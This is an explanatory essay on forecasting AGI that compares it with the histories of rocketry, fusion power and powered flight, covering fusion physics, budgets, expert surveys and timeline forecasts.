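Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He derived an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

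Δv = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch, and m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does empty. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, which would require a ratio of about 12,000. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuel would work and gunpowder wouldn't.

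Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, and the first one did so 41 years later. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere, about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched. Both men were right about what was possible, but they couldn't have worked out from their calculations how long it would take. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples, and that the method shows a plausible pathway given enough resources but doesn't predict a date.

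Epoch wants researchers to apply the method to what advanced AI could build. They would choose a technology, assume a number of AI workers with a given ability and speed, and estimate the time or resources needed to build it. The only public example Epoch could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double in weeks. Such estimates can be useful even if nobody knows what superintelligence will be like, because if a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

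For AGI, the method works much better for hardware than for intelligence. Engineers can calculate how efficient a chip could become, but they have no counterpart to Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation that would let them calculate a network's intelligence from its design. Scaling laws come closest, but they predict only a model's loss.

Brain emulation is an exception because it requires an accurate copy of a brain, not a theory of intelligence. The plan is to scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it. This would require a scanner that can map about 10¹⁴ synapses, a good enough model of a neuron, and a computer large enough to run the simulation. Researchers can work on each of these and measure how far short they are. The biggest unknown is still how much detail the copy needs. A sound plan for emulation would strengthen the case that AGI is possible, but AI companies are not building their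 systems this way, so it would not show whether language models can reach AGI.

### Three questions for each obstacle

For any obstacle, we can ask whether overcoming it would violate known physics, whether an existing system has already overcome it, and how fast researchers are making progress on it. A working system is the best evidence that an obstacle isn't permanent, even if nobody knows how to copy that system, as with the brain. Forecasts depend on the rate of progress, which nobody can measure when the obstacle is a missing algorithm. Researchers know roughly how fast they are improving existing algorithms, but those rates don't show how soon someone will think of the missing one.

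| Obstacle | Would passing it break known physics? | Does any existing system pass it? | How fast is it moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | Yes, for computers that erase information; reversible computers could avoid it | No | It doesn't move, and today's chips are still millions of times less efficient |
| NP-hardness | No; the limit is mathematical, and rests on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ | No known system solves every case exactly and quickly, and neither do people | The limit doesn't move, but solvers can handle many large cases |
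| Chip efficiency | Not until the Landauer limit, although present chip technology has a lower ceiling | Possibly the brain, depending on how much computing it does | Efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | No, although moving data always takes some time and energy | Probably the brain, which stores and processes information in the same places | Slowly on each chip, faster when designers link many chips |
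| Grid power | No | Yes, data centres that generate their own electricity | Large sites are growing quickly, but new transmission lines can take a decade |
| Missing algorithms | No | Yes, the brain, which learns continually and from few examples | Nobody knows |

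## Fusion power as an analogy for AI

People who doubt that engineers always solve their problems quickly often cite fusion power. Physicists have known since the 1930s that light atomic nuclei release energy when they fuse, and governments have paid for reactor research since the 1950s. But no fusion plant has supplied electricity to a grid, and people have long joked that fusion is always 20 or 30 years away. If a technology with such well-understood physics can take this long, perhaps AGI can too. The comparison's relevance to AI depends on why fusion has taken so long.

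### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron, which carries about 80% of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which carries the rest. A power plant would capture the neutrons and use their heat to make steam. The helium nucleus has an electric charge, so it can stay in the fuel and help keep it hot.

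Nuclei repel each other, and they fuse often enough to be useful only at around 100 million degrees. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas in which the electrons have come loose from the nuclei, and it loses heat very quickly. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how well a reactor has to hold this heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive a modern version of his criterion. The plasma keeps itself hot without outside help, which physicists call ignition, when the heat from the helium nuclei matches the losses from radiation and leakage:

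0.2 × n²⟨σv⟩E / 4 = Cn²√T + 3nT / τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, E is the energy from one reaction, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and C is a constant. The energy confinement time, τ, is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it.

Below about 50 million degrees, radiation removes more heat than the helium supplies, so even perfect insulation wouldn't be enough. At higher temperatures, the equation gives the density and confinement time that a reactor needs. Physicists often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get the triple product, nTτ. For deuterium and tritium, ignition takes a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV (about 160 million °C). The keV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature.

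A reactor can reach this threshold with either thin or highly compressed fuel. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. Lasers can compress the fuel so much that holding the heat for a ten-billionth of a second is enough.

### From the first tokamaks to the National Ignition Facility

The tokamak, a Soviet invention, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber with magnetic fields. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, list the triple products that tokamaks and other machines have achieved. The table compares some of them with the ignition threshold:

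| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million times too low |
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 times too low |
| Alcator A, US | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 times too low |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 times too low |
| TFTR, US | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 times too low |
| ITER, France | 2039 (planned) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 2.6 times above |

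All of these except ZETA are tokamaks. Between T-3 and TFTR, the triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years. It doubled every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's record since. The next step required a much larger machine or much stronger magnets, and nobody finished building one. If the trend had continued after 1995, a tokamak would have reached the threshold in about 1998. That date is a little optimistic, because TFTR set its record at 43 keV, where the threshold is higher than at 14 keV.

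The fusion trend is a warning about AI's growth curves. It covered more than four orders of magnitude in a quarter of a century, but it continued only while somebody paid for the next machine.

Laser fusion uses a different method and got further. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, aims 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder turns the light into X-rays, which crush a capsule of fuel about a millimetre across. In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, as Thomas reported in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022). It was the first time controlled fusion had released more energy than the experimenters applied to the target.

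The best shot so far came on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Much of the recent improvement came from the capsule. Its carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which keeps the fuel from heating too early. Researchers used to put the tungsten in a layer with sharp edges, which probably made the shell mix with the fuel. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), describes a newer design in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls smoothly. This design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the older one. The change is comparable to a better algorithm in AI because it raised output without a more energetic laser.

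A statement that fusion has "produced more energy than it used" is hard to interpret without knowing which energy input it refers to. Under 1% of NIF's laser energy ends up in the fuel, and the lasers need about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot. The same two shots therefore have very different gains:

| Fusion energy divided by | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the fuel absorbed (fuel gain) | over 100 | several hundred |
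| Laser energy on the target (target gain) | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Electricity drawn (wall-plug gain) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A power plant also loses energy when it turns heat into electricity. If it converts 40% of the heat, a laser as inefficient as NIF's would need a target gain of about 370 to power itself. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical laser fusion needs a target gain of at least 100, assuming a much more efficient laser. With a 10% efficient laser and a gain of 100, 1 megajoule of electricity would produce 0.1 megajoules of light, which would release 10 megajoules of heat. The plant would turn that heat into 4 megajoules of electricity, use 1 to power the laser again, and have 3 left to sell.

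Magnetic fusion needs a lower gain than laser fusion, probably 20 or more, because far more of the heating energy reaches the plasma. But its highest gain is still the roughly 0.6 that JET achieved in 1997. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in one experiment, eight times NIF's record, with a gain of only 0.37.

### Dates that depended on budgets

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) planned how to get from experiments to a demonstration power plant. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains no single date. It describes five programmes, or "Logics", which differ mainly in their budgets:

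| Programme | Funding | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | A fixed level of research | Might never be built |
| Logic II | Slow growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Ample but limited | Late 1990s |
| Logic IV | Money only a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests met at once | Around 1990 |

ERDA estimated that the plant would take roughly $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars. Its planners warned that the dates depended heavily on how optimistic one was about the technical results, and that a faster programme could be riskier.

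The US did not spend the money. By 1990 it had spent about $11 billion on fusion since the programme began, compared with the 1976 estimate of about $36 billion for the whole programme (both in 1990 dollars). By then planners had moved the target date for the demonstration plant to about 2020, and even this date required larger budgets.

Instead, the budgets fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* records that in 1995 Congress gave the programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had asked for and told the department to expect no growth. In 1998 Congress ordered the department to leave ITER, the international project to build the largest tokamak. The US rejoined a few years later.

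Laser fusion had more money, but mostly for weapons research. NIF's main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. When it reached ignition in 2022, the US was spending $580 million a year on weapons research using laser fusion and similar methods. The Energy Department requested $3 million to develop those methods as a source of power.

So the delay is partly a result of political choices. But the planners who tied the dates to budgets were also asking for those budgets, and nobody tested whether Logic V would have worked. NIF was well funded, yet its planners badly misjudged the difficulty. Its cost rose from about $1 billion to $3.5 billion. Its first experiments, from 2009, fell far short of ignition, and in 2015 a government review couldn't tell whether ignition was possible there. NIF first achieved ignition seven years later.

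ITER's schedule has slipped repeatedly. In 2016 its managers planned to start using deuterium and tritium in 2035, but in 2024 they moved the date to 2039, so eight years of work brought the goal only four years closer. ITER should release ten times the power that heats its plasma, but it will not generate electricity.

Private companies promise much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027, also after a delay. The company wants to follow it with a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

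Other companies are at an earlier stage. Inertia Enterprises raised $450 million and licensed nearly 200 Livermore patents to develop laser fusion (Inertia Enterprises, 2026). Pacific Fusion has begun building a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026). Fuse claims the highest neutron yield of any fusion company, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026). NIF's best shot released over two million times as many.

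Brunton (2026), NIF's director, explains in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the facility has temporarily limited its laser to 1.9 megajoules, below full power, because delays in funding for repairs let debris damage the optics. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should allow shots that release more than 30 megajoules, and Brunton expects the upgraded laser to begin operating in 2032 if it is funded.

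### The claim that AGI is further away than fusion

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, written when ITER was still aiming for 2035, turns the comparison into an argument. Its author describes two unnamed technologies and asks which will come first:

| | Technology A (fusion) | Technology B (AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | People fully understand the physical laws | Nobody agrees on how or whether it would work |
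| Design | Scientists agree that a blueprint will work | Most think existing designs will fail at any size |
| Money | A worldwide project with tens of billions of dollars | The largest projects cost tens of millions |

The author concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away, and gives fusion less than a 50% chance of reaching "positive energy" by 2035.

One commenter objected that experts have kept finding fusion harder than they expected, while AI has often turned out easier. The author answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since the 19th-century inventor Charles Babbage. Both descriptions are partly right. Early researchers badly underestimated how long general intelligence would take, but many later experts have been surprised by how fast particular abilities arrived.

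Another commenter objected to the comparison of funding because budgets show what politicians and the public think of a technology, which is weak evidence about how hard it is. The figures also weren't comparable, because one was the cost of building ITER over many years and the other was the cost of training a single model. A fair comparison would count all the chips AI researchers bought over the same period.

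The same commenter disputed that scientists agree about the design. The author replied that about 99% of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak could release more energy than it consumes. Both claims can be true, because scientists can agree on the physics without agreeing that a tokamak would make a practical power plant. A tokamak that produces more energy than it consumes could still be far too expensive to sell electricity.

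A third reply was that fusion itself is easy and only controlled fusion is hard. The first hydrogen bomb exploded in 1952. On this view AGI resembles the bomb, because it would sustain itself once built. But this assumes that AI's improvement feeds on itself strongly enough to keep going, which nobody has established. Also, a company that wants AGI to do useful work and stay within its instructions needs something more like a reactor.

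The commenter who made the bomb comparison also argued the other side. Fusion happens spontaneously in every star, whereas nobody has observed intelligence beyond Earth. This may show that intelligence rarely evolves, but it is weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to build on a planet where it already exists.

The post's main weakness is that it treats ignorance of what AGI requires as evidence that AGI is far away. Fusion researchers know the relevant laws, so they can calculate how far they are from a working reactor, and the answer is discouraging. AI researchers can't make a similar calculation for AGI, which should make forecasts less certain in both directions and leave open the possibility that AGI is close.

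The premise about money has become the least accurate. In 2026 the largest cloud companies spend more in an average week than all private fusion companies together had raised by mid-2025, a little under $10 billion. If funding is a good guide to which technology will arrive first, AGI is now the more likely of the two.

The premise about designs has weakened. Some prominent researchers still think language models lack essential ideas, but larger and better-trained models have since done many things that sceptics expected them never to do. The premise about theory still holds. ITER's delay supports the author's pessimism about 2035, but NIF reached a target gain above 1 in 2022 by a different method. Whether that counts as "positive energy" depends on which gain the author meant.

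World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?*, a 2025 blog post, offers a newer version of the argument. It grants that fusion is always 20 years away, but adds that fusion researchers at least know that fusion occurs and what is stopping them, whereas computer scientists can't agree on what AGI is. This is a good objection to anyone who promises AGI by a certain date without defining it, but it isn't evidence that machines will stop gaining abilities. A program that could do any office job would transform the economy whether or not people agreed to call it AGI.

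### What fusion's history supports

Fusion, like the Moon landing, shows that knowing physics permits a technology isn't enough to predict when it will be built. Nuclear fission belongs to the same branch of physics but was developed much faster. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and a team in Chicago had a working reactor four years later. Fission needs only enough uranium in the right arrangement, while fusion needs extreme temperatures. People in 1950 who knew that physics permitted both kinds of power plant couldn't have inferred from this that fission plants were a few years away and fusion plants more than 75.

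The joke that fusion is always 30 years away criticises forecasters, and the record supports the criticism. Under the middle of the five US programmes planned in 1976, a demonstration plant was 22 years away, and by 1990 the target was 30 years away. But the 1976 planners had stated what their dates depended on, and that condition wasn't met. A missed date is also weak evidence that the next one is wrong. Critics who had watched NIF fail for years had good reason to doubt it in 2015, but had been proved wrong by 2022.

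Fusion was slow both because governments spent too little and because plasma was harder to control than anyone expected. The more the delay was due to underfunding, the less reason it gives to expect AI to be slow, since AI has plenty of money. But AI developers could meet technical surprises like those in fusion however much they spend. Fusion's history is therefore a better reason to doubt confident predictions of AGI by a certain year than to expect any particular delay.

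One commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example of a project that was never built, although neither physics nor difficulty prevented it. In the 1940s the German government planned a railway network with tracks three metres apart, about twice the normal width, which needed no dramatic new technology. People have since landed on the Moon and put computers in their pockets, which would have seemed much less likely. A technology with a clear design therefore won't necessarily arrive before others that seem less likely.

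### The Sun and the brain

A commenter remarked that fusion is "a little over eight minutes away", meaning the Sun, whose light takes that long to reach us. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy, but it is poor evidence that a fusion power plant can work, because even its centre produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, compared with about 1,400 for a human body at rest.

The Sun is bright because it is enormous. It fuses ordinary hydrogen, which reacts so slowly that a typical proton in the core lasts billions of years before fusing. A piece of the core that produced one gigawatt of heat, about a third of the heat a large nuclear power station produces, would fill a cube 150 metres on each side, weigh more than 500 million tonnes and need a star's gravity to hold it together.

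Fusion engineers have to outdo their natural example, the Sun, on power density, the quantity that matters most to them. ITER's plasma is supposed to release about 600,000 watts per cubic metre, or 2,000 times as much as the centre of the Sun. To do that, it has to be about ten times as hot, use a different fuel and be confined by magnets instead of gravity.

The brain is a much better existence proof for AI than the Sun is for fusion power. It already does the job that AI developers want a machine to do, and a machine could be useful even if it were a thousand times less efficient. A fusion reactor that was a thousand times less powerful for its size than the Sun would be unacceptable.

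Like the Sun, the brain could turn out to depend on something difficult to reproduce. But nobody has found a physical quantity, comparable to the Sun's gravity, that the brain has and computers can't get.

### Where the two technologies differ

The history of a technology depends a great deal on how people develop it. Fusion and AI differ in five ways that affect how long a field can keep going without reaching its final goal:

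| Feature | Fusion power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness before the goal | Almost none as a source of electricity | Many uses well below human level |
| Smallest useful unit | A plant costing billions of dollars | A small model on a phone |
| Time per experiment | Years or decades for a new machine | Hours for a small model, months for the largest |
| Spending | Fell in the US for decades, with private money rising recently | Growing very fast |
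| Revenue along the way | None from electricity | Tens of billions of dollars a year |

A reactor that produces 90% of the electricity it uses is worthless to a power company, but an AI system that can do 90% of a task may save its user a lot of time. AI developers can therefore use the income from one model to help pay for the next, while fusion developers have to persuade governments or investors to pay for decades of work before the first sale.

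The pace of experiments may matter even more. NIF passed a target gain of 1 only eight times between December 2022 and April 2025, while a laser power plant would have to do it about ten times a second. Over a period that long, AI researchers can train thousands of small models, and can often predict from them how a larger one will behave. A tokamak designer can't learn nearly as much from a tabletop model, because a small plasma loses its heat too quickly.

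AI looks more like fusion in some of its uses. A self-driving car that needs human rescue every hour still needs a driver, so most of the economic value comes only when the system is extremely reliable. The largest training runs are also getting slower and more expensive to repeat, and their growth depends on investors who expect future revenue. If that revenue falls short, AI's trends could stop, as the triple product's did, because nobody pays for the next machine.

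### The example of flight

People who expect AGI soon often prefer a comparison with aeroplanes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, made the comparison carefully in a 2021 LessWrong post, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He imagines an argument before the first aeroplane flew. One side compares engines with birds and says engines will soon be powerful enough for their weight. The other side objects that birds are complicated, that nobody understands how they soar, and that they use energy far more efficiently than any machine.

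The objections to the engine argument were true but had little bearing on when people would fly. Evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs that are hard to understand, even when a much simpler design would work. Birds would be just as intricate whether aeroplanes were easy or hard to build. Kokotajlo argues that the same is true of the brain, so its complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build.

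He proposes looking for the few variables that matter most. For aeroplanes, an important one was the engine's power-to-weight ratio. For AI, he suggests the size of the network and the amount of training. Once these are high enough, he expects researchers to work out the rest by trial and error. He presents this only as weak evidence that the brain is a reasonable yardstick.

The history of flight also shows the limits of this method. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a 52-horsepower engine in 1903, while the Wright brothers had a 12-horsepower one. Langley's engine was nearly four times as powerful for its weight, but his aeroplane crashed into the Potomac river on both attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had concentrated on control and wing shape. Engine power for weight, the variable that looked most important, wasn't sufficient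 for flight.

The Wrights tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides in 1902 before they added an engine. Langley had tested unpiloted models, but he tried his full-sized machine only twice. Cheap, frequent experiments let the Wrights find problems they hadn't foreseen. AI research is much closer to this way of working than fusion research is.

Kokotajlo's argument removes a common reason for pessimism, but it doesn't establish when advanced AI will arrive. Fusion also had a key variable, and physicists increased it 40,000-fold without getting a power plant. People can easily pick the analogy that fits what they already expect, whether that is success (flight) or delay (fusion). Comparing how quickly each field can run experiments and pay for the next step is more informative than counting famous successes and failures.

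### How good forecasts have been

Forecasts about flight were poor until shortly before it was achieved. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years. Wilbur Wright was one of the best-informed people in the world on the subject, but he later admitted telling his brother in 1901, two years before he flew himself, that people wouldn't fly for 50 years.

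In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

A date about 20 years away is convenient because it is close enough to attract interest but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also point out that experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, but people predicting human-level AI get very little quick feedback and have very little scope to break the problem down. Their findings are a reason to give less weight to any individual's date.

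If forecasters were well informed, their estimates of the remaining time should on average shrink by a year each year. In recent surveys of AI researchers, the estimates have shrunk faster. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. Forecasts for fusion have instead kept moving later. But a 13-year change from one survey to the next also suggests that the earlier answers had little evidence behind them.

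The wording of the question matters even more. Researchers asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a combined date of 2116, while the combined date for every task was 2047. These dates should be close together, since occupations consist of tasks.

Current forecasts differ partly because forecasters count different achievements as AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has two questions with different criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), do well on a language test and the mathematics part of a US college-entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a longer Turing test that includes images and sound, answer difficult questions in many subjects, write programs, and assemble a model car with a robot.

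The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked for something more demanding: a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. The table sets these dates beside those for fusion:

| Forecast or target | What has to happen | Date |
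|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Helion | Fusion electricity for Microsoft | 2028 |
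| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | A fusion plant on the grid | Early 2030s |
| ITER | Operation with deuterium and tritium | 2039 |

The experts' date of 2050 implies only a roughly 40% chance of AGI by then. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. However, the institute has reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

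Fusion has a similar problem with definitions. Someone who predicted in 2020 that fusion would reach breakeven by 2023 was right if they meant target gain, which NIF achieved, but wrong if they meant net electricity. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, made this distinction carefully when she announced the 2022 result. She thought a few decades of research could put engineers in a position to build a laser power plant, much later than the companies' targets. The companies also need investors, so their targets deserve less weight than forecasts by people with no financial stake.

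The 2032 Metaculus forecast for AI and the experts' 2050 forecast are compatible. A system could pass all the Metaculus tests in 2032 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at much of their work.
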